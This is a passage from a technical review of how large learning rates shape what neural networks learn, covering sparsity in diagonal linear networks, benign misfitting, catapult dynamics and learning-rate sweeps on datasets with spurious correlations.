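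Andriushchenko et al. found that staying longer at the large rate gave sparser features and lower test error. You et al. had reported that, on ImageNet, lowering the rate as soon as the loss stopped falling at each stage saved 10% of the epochs without lowering accuracy. The saving was small, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that the benefit of staying longer at a given rate varies. Andriushchenko et al. also say it is unclear whether sparser features cause the lower test error on natural images.

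Theorists have examined the claim in diagonal linear networks. Such a network predicts $\sum_i u_i v_i x_i$. Each feature $x_i$ therefore has weight $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, but the network trains $u_i$ and $v_i$ separately. The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$, and the gradient for $v_i$ is proportional to $u_i$, so weights grow faster as they get larger. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Training in tiny steps from very small initial values finds a set whose absolute values have nearly the smallest possible sum, and such a set usually uses few features. Training from large initial values spreads the weight over many features.

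Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out what larger steps change. Let $z$ be the learning rate times the gradient with respect to $\beta_i$. One step replaces $u_i$ by $u_i - z v_i$ and $v_i$ by $v_i - z u_i$, so

$$u_i^2 - v_i^2 \;\longrightarrow\; (1 - z^2)\,(u_i^2 - v_i^2).$$

With infinitesimal steps, this difference never changes. Steps of ordinary size shrink it, as if training had started from smaller initial values, which should favour sparse solutions. But the difference shrinks most for the features with the largest gradients, and the more it shrinks for a feature, the less weight training puts on that feature.

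In full-batch training, the features that matter have the largest gradients at the start, so most of this penalty falls on them. When SGD uses one example at a time, the gradients are noisy and similar in size across all features, so the penalty is spread nearly evenly. In simulations with 20 examples and 30 features, of which three mattered, larger steps improved the predictions of SGD and worsened those of full-batch training. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise found that large steps without mini-batch noise don't generally lead to the sparsest solution.

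Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, show that this account leaves out a second effect. They call the accumulated penalty the Gain, a term from Even and colleagues, and the missing effect the Drift. Each step adds the following amounts for each feature:

$$\text{Gain: } -\log|1 - z^2| \qquad\qquad \text{Drift: } \log\left|\frac{1+z}{1-z}\right| - 2z$$

The Drift can offset the Gain by making it easier to put weight on a feature in the direction the gradients have been pushing it. With $z = 0.5$, a step adds 0.29 to the Gain and 0.10 to the Drift. If the next step has $z = -0.5$, it adds another 0.29 to the Gain but subtracts 0.10 from the Drift. Early in training, when gradients keep the same sign for many steps, both build up. Once training oscillates at the edge of stability, the Drift stops growing while the Gain continues to grow.

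The smallest example has two training examples and three features. One exact solution puts a weight of 3.1 on the third feature alone, and another puts about 2.2 on each of the other two. Full-batch training with a learning rate of 0.3 ended up close to the first, sparse solution. At 0.4, training reached the edge of stability and put more weight on the other two features.

The cap on sharpness also explains this. The sparse solution has a sharpness of at least 6.2, while the denser one's can be as low as 4.4. A rate of 0.3 allows sharpness up to 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7, so training can settle at the sparse solution. A rate of 0.4 allows only 5, which rules out the sparse solution and forces training to settle at least two-thirds of the way towards the denser one. In this example the flatter solution uses more features, so a large rate can't favour both flatness and sparsity.

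Mini-batches don't guarantee a sparse solution either. In a larger test with 48 examples and 768 features, of which four mattered, Sanyal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.35 at first and 0.05 later. Both full-batch training and SGD with batches of 12 failed to recover the four features accurately. A modified update rule that shifts the Gain towards features with small gradients came much closer. So the older claim that large steps lead to sparse features holds only for some combinations of rate, batch size and data. The evidence on real networks is thinner. Sanyal and colleagues tracked similar quantities in an image transformer and saw the Drift level off while the Gain kept growing, but they regard this as only suggestive.

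Where large steps do give sparse features, that sparsity discourages memorisation, because storing examples one by one takes a separate feature for each. If a core and a spurious feature both predict the training labels, using only one is sparser than using both, but sparsity doesn't determine which one the network keeps.

Sparsity can also remove features a network already has. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) started a diagonal linear network from features learned in earlier training and fine-tuned it on a task that needed only some of them. Large learning rates made the network forget many of the features the new task didn't use, while small rates kept it closer to its earlier features and still let it fit the new task.

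## Large steps that misfit the training data and still predict well

In the patch experiment, the large learning rate changed the order in which the network learned, but the network still fitted its training data once the rate came down. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a model trained at a large rate that predicts new examples well without fitting its training data. It does far worse on the training examples than a model that always answers zero. They call this benign misfitting, the reverse of benign overfitting, where a model fits every training label and still predicts new examples well.

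The model is linear and trains on squared error. Its labels contain no noise, so the misfit isn't a way of ignoring wrong labels.

### One example and one step

Each input consists of one informative number and $d$ nuisance numbers. The informative number is the label multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the signal strength. The nuisance numbers have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to the label. Test labels have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so always predicting 0 gives a test error of 1. The learner is not given the informative direction in the input.

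Suppose there is a single training example, with label 1:

$$x = (\sqrt{\gamma},\; v), \qquad \|v\|^2 = d .$$

If the weights start at zero, one gradient step on half the squared error sets them to $\eta x$. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each number in the input by the matching number in the training example, adds up the products and scales the sum by $\eta$. On the training example itself, this gives $\eta(\gamma + d)$, so the training error is

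$$E_{\text{train}} = \big(\eta(\gamma + d) - 1\big)^2 .$$

On a new input with label $y$, the informative numbers contribute $\eta\gamma y$. The nuisance numbers of the two inputs are unrelated, so their products average zero and add only noise, with variance $\eta^2 d$. The test error is therefore

$$E_{\text{test}} = (\eta\gamma - 1)^2 + \eta^2 d .$$

The quantity $\eta\gamma$ is the model's response to the informative number, and it should be 1.

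Take $\gamma = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$. Fitting the training example exactly requires $\eta = 1/1{,}100$. The response is then only 0.09, so the model's predictions are about eleven times too small, and its test error is 0.83. Setting the derivative of $E_{\text{test}}$ to zero gives the best rate for new inputs:

$$\eta = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma^2 + d} = \frac{1}{110},$$

which is ten times larger. The response rises to 0.91 and the test error drops to 0.09. On the training example, however, the model now predicts 10 instead of 1, a training error of 81.

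On the training example, each nuisance number is multiplied by itself. These squares can't cancel, and they contribute 9.1 of the predicted 10. On new inputs, some products are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel.

Ranade and Sahai give a physical version with noisy sensors. The numbers above correspond to 1,001 sensors measuring the same quantity, each with a noise variance of about 10. Nobody knows how strongly each sensor responds, so an engineer records one set of reference readings while the quantity is known to be 1. To estimate a new value, the engineer multiplies each sensor's new reading by its reference reading and averages the results. Most of the noise averages out because the noise in the new readings is independent of the noise in the reference readings. Applying the same rule to the reference readings themselves squares each sensor's noise, so the estimate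 is about 11 instead of the true value of 1.

A learner that knew the informative direction could predict every training and test label correctly. But when the direction is unknown, each possible direction has a mirror image that would have produced the same training example. Any linear rule that isn't a multiple of the training example favours one of the two, and a wrong choice hurts it more than a right choice helps. Ranade and Sahai prove that no linear rule improves on the trade-off between training and test error when averaged over all the directions consistent with the data, although a nonlinear rule can.

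### Two sample thresholds

The model becomes a weighted sum of the $n$ training examples. All the examples have the same informative number, and their nuisance parts are perpendicular to one another. The best sums give each example the same weight, $s/n$. The response to the informative number is then $\gamma s$, the noise on new inputs has variance $ds^2/n$, and the prediction on every training example is $(\gamma + d/n)\,s$.

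Fitting the training data exactly requires $s = 1/(\gamma + d/n)$, which makes the response $\gamma n/(\gamma n + d)$. This is close to 1 only when $n$ is much larger than $d/\gamma$. For good predictions on new inputs, $s$ should be close to $1/\gamma$, which leaves noise of variance $d/(\gamma^2 n)$. This variance is small once $n$ is much larger than $d/\gamma^2$, which is lower than the first threshold by a factor of $\gamma$.

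For a signal strength of 100 and 50,000 nuisance dimensions, Ranade and Sahai put the thresholds at 5 and 500 examples. Even with 500 examples, the exact fit has a test error of 0.25. The best weighted sum reaches the same error with about 15 examples.

Between the thresholds, good predictions are impossible without a bad fit. If the test error is at most $\varepsilon$ and $\rho = \gamma n/d$, then

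$$E_{\text{train}} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{1 - (1+\rho)\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\rho}\right)^2$$

whenever the numerator is positive. With 100 examples, $\rho$ is 0.2, so any weighted sum with a test error of 0.1 or less has a training error of at least 9.6.

### One pass at a large rate

Stochastic gradient descent can find such a solution by itself if it uses each example once. Ranade and Sahai follow it through 100 examples at a rate of 0.0002 and compare it with a rate of 0.00001, which is low enough for repeated training. Their formulas give these errors after one pass:

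| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers zero | 1 | 1 |
| One pass at 0.00001 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| One pass at 0.0002 | 23.7 | 0.067 |
| Exact fit | 0 | 0.70 |
| Weighted sum with the lowest test error | 22.2 | 0.048 |

When a new example arrives, its nuisance part is perpendicular to the weights, so only the informative number affects the prediction. Each step multiplies the response's remaining shortfall by $1 - \eta\gamma = 0.98$, so after 100 steps the response has reached 0.87. Each step also adds the current example's nuisance part to the weights, far more strongly than an exact fit would. This doesn't affect later predictions during the pass, because no later training example shares that part.

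An engineer watching this run would not notice the misfit. Training software usually logs the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, and here that squared error falls from 1 to about 0.02. The test error also falls. The training error of 23.7 appears only when someone evaluates the finished model on the examples it has already trained on.

One full-batch step at a rate of 0.01 would do slightly better, with a test error of 0.05, so neither the noise nor the order of the examples is essential. The rate doesn't need precise tuning either. Ranade and Sahai prove that for large problems, any rate that is well above $1/(\gamma n)$, well below $\gamma/d$ and no larger than $1/\gamma$ brings the test error close to zero. At their recommended rate, the error is larger than the best possible by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma^2 n/d$, because a constant rate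 gives later examples less weight than earlier ones.

### Why the examples can't be reused

The large rate fails as soon as training repeats an example. In the one-example case with a rate of 1/110, each step multiplies the error on the training example by $1 - \eta(\gamma + d) = -9$. The first step takes the prediction for that example from 0 to 10, so the error goes from −1 to 9. A second step takes the prediction to −80 and raises the test error from 0.09 to about 74.

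The 100-example run has the same problem. Training on fresh examples is stable for any rate below $2/\gamma = 0.02$, but training repeatedly on one example is stable only below $2/(\gamma + d)$, or about 0.00004. The run's rate of 0.0002 is a hundredth of the first limit but five times the second. When Ranade and Sahai continued for two more passes, the loss spiked and both the training and the test error got worse. Shuffling the examples moved the spikes but did not remove them.

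The networks that Cohen and colleagues trained above the usual stability limit did not diverge, because the curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move. The curvature here is fixed, so the error does not come back down. Ranade and Sahai hypothesise that, in larger models, stability on fresh examples may be what matters in the first pass through a dataset. If so, gradient clipping, which shortens unusually large steps, could do harm by removing the overshoots that make the first pass work.

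### The trace each example leaves

A model can misfit an example and still store it. After the pass at the large learning rate, the model predicts between 2.2 and 10.9 on its training examples, where the correct answer is 1. A model that had skipped one of them would predict about 0.86 for it. Training on an example therefore makes the model worse at that example, and a memorisation score built like Feldman's would be negative. Yet the example's nuisance part is strongly present in the weights. Ranade and Sahai point out that unusually large errors could reveal which examples were in the training set, just as unusually small errors do in ordinary models.

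These stored nuisance parts also make the model easy to attack. Suppose an adversary may change an input's nuisance numbers but not its informative number, so that the correct answer stays the same. Random nuisance numbers mostly cancel, but an adversary can choose changes that all push the prediction the same way. If the typical change per number is $\delta$ and the model responds fully to the informative number, the prediction can move by at least

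$$\frac{\delta\, d}{\gamma \sqrt{n}} .$$

With 100 examples and 50,000 nuisance numbers, changes of 0.1 in the nuisance numbers can move a prediction by 5, even though the labels have a standard deviation of only 1. Keeping the movement below 1 would take 2,500 examples. The exact fit's predictions move by about 0.8, but only because they are all six times too small.

The model contains no rare examples worth storing, since a training example's nuisance part never appears again. If some test inputs were near copies of training examples, such as a second photograph of a puffin from below, the large-rate model would have an error of about 23.7 on them and the exact fit would have none. Given the errors in the table, the exact fit would do better overall if near copies made up more than about 2.6% of the test data. In Feldman's terms, the large step predicts better only if the coupling between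 training examples and new inputs is very weak.

The advantage also depends on measuring squared error. The exact fit and the best weighted sum are multiples of each other, so their predictions always have the same sign. If the task were only to predict the label's sign, both would be wrong on about 7% of test inputs with 100 examples, and the large-rate pass on about 8%. Ranade and Sahai note that the exact fit already works as a classifier between the two thresholds. Their result gives a reason to take large steps when a model must predict a quantity, but not when it must classify inputs, such as telling landbirds from waterbirds.

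### Oscillation that never settles

Lu and colleagues, whose work on weak and strong features was discussed earlier, study a classifier that also never fits most of its training data. Unlike the linear model above, this classifier trains on the same examples many times.

Each input has three parts, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1. One part contains the weak feature, a fixed vector $v$ multiplied by $y$. In most examples, another part contains the strong feature, a longer fixed vector $u$, also multiplied by $y$. The rest is random noise. The network has $m$ neurons for each label. Each neuron processes the three parts separately and squares its positive responses. The network's output is the average response of the neurons for +1 minus the average for −1, and training fits this output to $y$.

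The main assumption is that whenever the network trains on an example with the strong feature, its output multiplied by $y$ differs from 1 by at least $\delta$, a constant between 0.2 and 0.8. The network must therefore keep overshooting and undershooting these labels throughout training. Lu and colleagues don't prove that any particular learning rate produces such a run, but they say that training would converge at a small rate and that too large a rate would push the weights out of the range they analyse.

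Given this assumption and some conditions on the data, they prove that with high probability the network's response to the weak feature reaches at least $\delta/4$ at some point in training, for at least one of the two labels. The network can then classify new inputs that have that label but lack the strong feature. The result requires a learning rate between $m/(4\|u\|^2)$ and $2m/(5\|u\|^2)$. At rates of $m/(6\|u\|^2)$ or less, which is two-thirds of the lower limit of that range, training converges and the response to the weak feature stays at its tiny initial size.

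The proof extends the earlier argument for a single example, in which the strong feature's rises and falls cancel out while the weak feature grows a little with each oscillation.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 16 examples, two of which lacked the strong feature. The strong feature had a length of 2, the weak feature 0.4 and the noise about 0.8. At a learning rate of 1.2, the outputs on the strong examples oscillated and the network learned the weak feature. At 0.1, the network didn't learn the weak feature and fitted the two examples without the strong feature mainly through their noise, in effect memorising them. The effect therefore occurred outside the conditions of the theorem, which requires the weak feature to be at most a hundredth as long as the strong one and would limit the learning rate here to between 0.5 and 0.8.

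The two unusual examples are more like the duck on the forest floor than the puffin. They are rare because they lack the strong feature, but they contain a feature that all 16 examples share, so the network can classify them without memorising them. The strong feature is sometimes missing but never misleading. Lu and colleagues estimate that the large learning rate improves test accuracy in proportion to the share of inputs that lack the strong feature.

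### The catapult mechanism

Learning rates above the usual stability limit can also make the training loss grow exponentially at first and then drop quickly to a small value. In *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, Meltzer and Liu (2023) credit Lewkowycz and colleagues with discovering this in wide networks in 2020, and prove that it also happens in a large class of models, including certain two-layer networks.

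A model with two weights is enough to show how it works. Let the output be $f = uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are now single numbers, let the correct output be 0, and let the loss be $f^2/2$. At the bottom of the valley, the curvature in the steepest direction is $\lambda = u^2 + v^2$. Working out one gradient step gives

$$f \;\to\; f\,(1 - \eta\lambda + \eta^2 f^2), \qquad\qquad \lambda \;\to\; \lambda - \eta f^2\,(4 - \eta\lambda).$$

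While $f$ is small, the output grows from step to step if $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$. But by the second formula, $\lambda$ shrinks as long as it is below $4/\eta$, and it shrinks faster as $f$ grows. The growing error therefore brings the curvature $\lambda$ back below $2/\eta$.

With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit $2/\eta$ is 20. If $u = 5$ and $v = 0.1$, the output starts at 0.5 and $\lambda$ at about 25. Over the first seven steps, the output alternates in sign and grows to about 4 in size, and the loss rises from 0.125 to about 8. By then $\lambda$ has fallen below 20, so the swings start to shrink. Three steps later the output is below 0.4, and $\lambda$ settles at about 13. If $\lambda$ had started above 40, each step would have raised it further, and training would normally have diverged.

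Ranade and Sahai's model can't produce a catapult, because its curvature doesn't depend on the weights. Its training error keeps rising throughout the useful pass. In Cohen and colleagues' networks, the curvature typically starts below the limit of $2/\eta$ and rises to it, whereas in a catapult it starts above the limit and ends below it.

A catapult leaves a network in a flatter region of the loss, which could reduce memorisation if storing odd examples requires high curvature. The two-weight model can't be used to test this because it has no features to choose between and no separate examples to store.

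### A proposal to train human-like networks by catapulting

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) builds a much larger hypothesis on this idea and rates the hypothesis "unlikely". People forget most of what they read but generalise well from little data, while language models can reproduce whole pages yet make odd mistakes. Gwern suggests that the models make these mistakes because they store too much. On this view, ordinary training settles at the nearest solution that fits the data, a collection of stored facts and shortcuts, and never reaches the simpler rule behind them.

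The proposed remedy is to train a far larger network than usual, with more than 10 trillion parameters and possibly more than 100 trillion, on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of text, perhaps 100 million words. The learning rate would rise and fall in cycles, so that high rates move the network out of its current solution and low rates let it settle into a better one. Gwern expects such a network to store little, because storage depends on precise weights that each cycle would disturb.

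Gwern offers several reasons for taking this seriously:

- Some small networks first memorise their training data and then, after much more training, begin to generalise, which researchers call grokking. Stronger regularisation, such as weight decay, makes this more likely.
- Training with a cyclical rate often looks worse than ordinary training while the rate is high and better once it falls. Gwern compares this with the way children make new kinds of mistakes while learning a new skill.
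- Some theoretical work suggests that image networks would need to be at least a hundred times larger to resist adversarial changes to their inputs.
- People with exceptional memories sometimes have trouble with abstraction. Gwern's examples include a man who remembered faces so exactly that he struggled to recognise them when they changed.

Each of these is an analogy or a result from another setting, and none shows that large learning rates cause the difference between people and language models. "Catapult" here includes a repeated search for new solutions, whereas Lewkowycz and colleagues described a single burst of instability. Larger networks alone probably wouldn't close the gap between people and language models. Under the usual scaling law for language models, even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss, though Gwern argues that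 such laws don't apply to this kind of training.

Gwern also predicts that catapulted networks would resist adversarial inputs. In Ranade and Sahai's linear model, however, the large step that improves ordinary predictions also makes them more sensitive to such inputs. A linear model may be a poor guide to a huge nonlinear network, but this result shows that a large learning rate can improve generalisation without making a model more robust.

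The essay proposes tests that need less compute. One is to train small language models on arithmetic, which the models of 2024 still got wrong in odd ways, and judge them only on the hardest problems. On average problems, a network that had memorised many answers could look better than one that had almost learned the rule. Another is to train small image networks with cyclical learning rates and check whether they become more robust to adversarial changes.

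Gwern doesn't treat all memorisation as harmful. The essay suggests that a network may need to retain some facts before it can find the rule that connects them, and that a few well-chosen examples are more useful than many redundant ones. Gwern also accepts that a catapulted network would do badly on tests of factual knowledge, and suggests letting it learn general rules first and then fine-tuning it on a large collection of facts.

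## Learning-rate sweeps on datasets with spurious correlations

The most direct way to test whether a large learning rate discourages spurious features is to train the same network many times, changing only the rate, and measure accuracy on test data where the spurious feature no longer helps. Barsbey and colleagues ran such sweeps on eleven datasets and found that accuracy generally rose with the rate. They attribute this to large rates making the network produce confident but wrong predictions on exceptions to the spurious correlation. The sweeps are good evidence of the effect, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

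### The datasets

Eight of the datasets contain a known spurious feature. Parity and moon-star are synthetic, the next four in the table combine or alter standard image collections, and the last two consist of photographs.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Bias-conflicting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | whether a long string of bits has an odd number of 1s | the same for a shorter string | 10% |
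| Moon-star | shape | quadrant of the image | 10% |
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | left digit | right digit, which is brighter | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | CIFAR-10 photograph | handwritten digit beside it | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of image corruption | 10% |
| Waterbirds | bird | background | 5% |
| CelebA | gender | hair colour | see below |

CelebA doesn't divide neatly into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, because most of the women in it, like most of the men, aren't blond. The smallest group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*). Barsbey and colleagues describe gender as the core feature and hair colour as the spurious one, which reverses the usual task, so their CelebA results may not be comparable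 with other papers'.

The remaining three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, have no deliberately added spurious features. Barsbey and colleagues included them to see whether large learning rates improve ordinary test accuracy by reducing reliance on hidden spurious features.

The reported metric for Waterbirds and CelebA is worst-group accuracy. For the synthetic and altered datasets, it is accuracy on test data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

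### Training and the range of rates

The sweeps covered a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (CNN), three sizes of ResNet and a Swin Transformer, a newer kind of image network. Most runs used SGD with a constant learning rate, batches of 100 and no penalty on the weights, and stopped when the network classified every training example correctly. The Swin Transformer started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Most results are averages over at least three runs.

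Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate until any one run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy, and excluded higher rates. The sweeps therefore cover only the workable range and can't show that a larger rate is always better. Choosing the cut-off by test accuracy also somewhat biases the results towards an upward trend, although a moderate decline would still have been visible.

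The main figures rescale every curve, which hides the size of the effect. The tables in the supplement give the lowest and highest accuracy in each sweep as percentages. The lowest accuracy usually occurs towards the low end of the range of learning rates and the highest towards the high end, but not necessarily at the endpoints.

| Dataset | Fully connected | Small CNN | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-101 |
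|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.7–76.1 | 88.2–91.5 | 68.3–91.5 | 55.7–86.4 | 61.6–85.3 |
| Double MNIST | 69.3–72.5 | 84.0–94.6 | 85.4–95.6 | 42.0–95.7 | 43.1–96.1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 35.2–35.4 | 24.5–41.7 | 26.2–47.5 | 23.3–34.4 | 24.9–33.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 46.9–51.9 | 43.6–48.5 | 35.2–47.8 | 36.3–45.5 | 37.8–47.2 |

Barsbey and colleagues made the last two datasets easier for the fully connected networks by raising the share of exceptions to 25%. Accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 85.7% on the parity dataset, where guessing scores 50%, and from 74.3% to 81.2% on moon-star. The Swin Transformer's worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. The tables contain no figures for Waterbirds, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

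The learning rate mattered most for large networks. On Double MNIST, it changed accuracy by 3 points in the fully connected network and by more than 50 in the two largest ResNets. This fits the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that larger models can rely more on spurious features, and shows that the damage also depends heavily on the rate. But a good rate didn't always make up for a poor choice of network. On Colored MNIST, the small CNN scored 88.2% at its worst rate, better than ResNet-50 at its best.

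Most of the benefit of a large learning rate came from the start of training. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.1 and cut it to 0.001 at different points. Waiting until step 1,000, which is only two passes through the 50,000 images at a batch size of 100, gave almost the full advantage of the large rate. They found the same pattern on Colored MNIST when they cut each rate to a tenth after 1,000 steps, and also when they trained with Adam, an adaptive optimiser.

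### Other settings that have a similar effect

Barsbey and colleagues then varied other training settings in ResNet-18. The table gives the highest accuracy in each sweep. In the first seven sweeps, the lowest accuracy in each sweep was about 68–73% on Colored MNIST, 24–26% on MNIST-CIFAR and 85–88% on Double MNIST. The last sweep kept the learning rate large and varied the L2 penalty. Its lowest accuracies on the same three datasets, in that order, were 92.2%, 46.9% and 96.7%.

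| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 46.4 | 95.7 |
| L1 penalty | 90.3 | 46.1 | 95.9 |
| L2 penalty | 89.7 | 47.1 | 97.1 |
| Focal loss | 91.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 91.0 | 34.1 | 95.8 |
| L2 penalty at a large learning rate | 94.3 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

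The L1 penalty discourages large weights in proportion to their absolute values, and the L2 penalty in proportion to their squares. Focal loss multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so it gives less weight to examples that the network already gets right. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

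Large learning rates are not clearly better than the alternatives on accuracy alone. The L2 penalty and small batches did slightly better on Double MNIST, and several other settings came within two points on Colored MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues make the broader claim that large rates consistently combine good accuracy with more use of the core feature and better compressibility, meaning that the network keeps its accuracy when they delete some of its neurons.

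The batch-size and momentum sweeps partly repeat the main experiment, because these settings are also not fully separate from the learning rate. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the next one, so a fraction of 0.99, the largest tested, makes a persistent gradient move the weights up to 100 times as far. Smaller batches make training noisier, as larger learning rates do, and the batches tested ranged from 100 examples down to 3.

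The results also count against two earlier explanations of why large rates help. If they helped simply by finding flatter regions of the loss, sharpness-aware minimisation should have helped about as much, but it was 13 points behind on MNIST-CIFAR. The sparse features that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied don't seem to be the cause either. Some rates were large enough to improve accuracy but too small to make the network's activity sparser, so Barsbey and colleagues conclude that sparsity is a later by-product.

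### What the networks respond to in photographs

To see which pixels affect a network's answer, Barsbey and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, changes it gradually into the real image $x$, and adds up how strongly the output $f$ responds to each pixel along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt .$$

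The resulting attribution map shows how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. On MNIST-CIFAR, networks trained at a large learning rate responded more to the photograph and less to the digit than networks trained at a small one. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at a small rate responded more to backgrounds, colours and textures, while those trained at a large rate responded more to the outlines of objects.

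Barsbey and colleagues trained ten networks at each of two learning rates. The CIFAR maps come only from test images that more than 75% of the large-rate networks classified correctly but fewer than 25% of the small-rate networks did. The maps can suggest why those images were difficult at a small rate, but they provide little information about typical images or images on which the small-rate networks did better.

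Two numerical measures provide broader evidence. The first is how widely the attribution spreads over the image, since background and texture are usually more spread out than an outline. The second is the share of attribution that falls on the background, as marked by a separate network. By both measures, networks trained on the CIFAR datasets at larger learning rates relied less on background and texture. Barsbey and colleagues report that the effects extend to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

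This agrees with Sadrtdinov and colleagues, who found by a different method that networks trained at the best learning rates relied less on background colour. But it doesn't establish that the background is spurious in CIFAR-10. The training and test images come from the same collection, so a background that predicts the label in the training set should usually predict it in the test set. The background could still mislead a network on unusual images, such as a ship on land, and Barsbey and colleagues argue that large learning rates help with such cases. However, a network that recognises objects better for some other reason would also rely less on backgrounds.

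### How confident errors could reweight the data

The proposed explanation begins with the early phase of training, when the network relies on the spurious feature at any learning rate. An example's margin is the score of its correct label minus the score of the wrong one. Fazla and Hashemi show, in their linear approximation of a wide network, that the margins start to change at these rates:

$$\text{bias-aligned: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta^c + \beta^s(2\alpha - 1)\big] \qquad \text{bias-conflicting: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta^c - \beta^s(2\alpha - 1)\big]$$

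Here $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features, and $\alpha$ is the share of bias-aligned examples. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta^c = 1$ and $\beta^s = 2$, the network gets better on the bias-aligned examples (rate 1.3) and worse on the exceptions (rate −0.3).

According to Barsbey and colleagues, a large learning rate then makes the weights and logits grow quickly. Larger logits make the network more confident in both its right and wrong answers. Suppose there are two classes, 10% of examples are exceptions, and the network favours the spurious answer by a margin of 1. Multiplying all logits by $k$ gives a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-k})$ on each bias-aligned example and $\log(1 + e^{k})$ on each exception.

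| Logit scale $k$ | Loss per bias-aligned example | Loss per exception | Exceptions' share of the loss | Exceptions' share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 32% | 23% |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 99% | 94% |

The last column adds up the sizes of the derivatives with respect to the margin. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two groups' losses grows in proportion to $ke^{k}$ when the margin is 1. In effect, the network trains as if the dataset had more exceptions than it does. Barsbey and colleagues compare this effect with methods such as Nam and colleagues' *Learning from Failure*, which deliberately give the exceptions more weight.

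They suggest that at a small learning rate, the updates from the exceptions are too weak to break the network's reliance on the spurious feature, so the network memorises the exceptions instead. At a large rate, each confident error causes a big update that disrupts the parts of the network that use the spurious feature. They compare this disruption to the catapult mechanism.

### Does a large rate cause the reweighting?

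The learning rate doesn't appear in the proof. Barsbey and colleagues take the link between large rates and large logits from earlier research. The exceptions also gain less influence than the loss suggests. As the scale rises from 0 to 5, the derivative for a single exception only about doubles, from 0.5 to 0.99. The exceptions dominate the gradient mainly because the derivatives for the bias-aligned examples shrink almost to zero, which can happen at any learning rate once the network is confident.

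A large rate can, however, make the network overshoot. In Bayat and colleagues' linear model, the spurious feature contributes $10\eta$ to the score after one step, and the gradients from the two groups of examples balance when that contribution is 2.2. A small rate approaches this point gradually, but with $\eta = 0.5$ the first step raises the contribution to 5. The exceptions then supply about 94% of the gradient, and the next step reduces the contribution to about 3.8.

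This corrects some of the reliance on the spurious feature, but it doesn't speed up learning of the core feature. The average derivative that increases the core weight is about 0.10 after the overshoot, compared with 0.18 at the balance point. For the benefit to last, the large updates would have to do something a linear model can't, such as permanently changing what some neurons respond to.

Barsbey and colleagues found signs of this in a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST. At a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the neurons that responded more to the digit than to the colour after about ten steps still did so at the end of training. Neurons that responded more to the colour were less likely to stay that way. In a fully connected network, one neuron's reliance on colour built up and then dropped after a large gradient update, which they presume was caused by exceptions.

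A second proposition is meant to explain why large gradients would weaken the spurious part of a network and spare the core part. Most of the conclusion follows from the assumption that the core part has already settled, so that exceptions produce no gradient there.

The main experimental evidence is that, across runs with different learning rates, test accuracy was correlated with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. The learning rate could have raised both without one causing the other. The peak share was also high at small learning rates. For ResNet-50 on Colored MNIST, it exceeded 80% at every learning rate, while test accuracy ranged from about 56% to 86%.

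Some of the other sweeps don't fit the explanation well. An L2 penalty limits the weights and so should limit the logits, yet adding one at a large learning rate improved accuracy on all three datasets. Focal loss directly gives relatively more weight to difficult examples, but on MNIST-CIFAR it scored 7 points lower than a large learning rate. Neither result rules the explanation out, because an L2 penalty can also make exceptions harder to memorise, and focal loss doesn't reproduce the large updates. A more direct test would keep the logits small at a large learning rate, or increase them at a small one.

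Barsbey and colleagues provide evidence against one rival explanation, from Puli and colleagues, who suggested that large learning rates protect against spurious features by making the margins more even across examples. Puli and colleagues had found more even losses in networks trained at a large rate, but on Double MNIST the losses were less even at a large rate. The average loss on bias-aligned examples was about 1% of the loss on exceptions at a small rate, and less than 0.001% at a large one.

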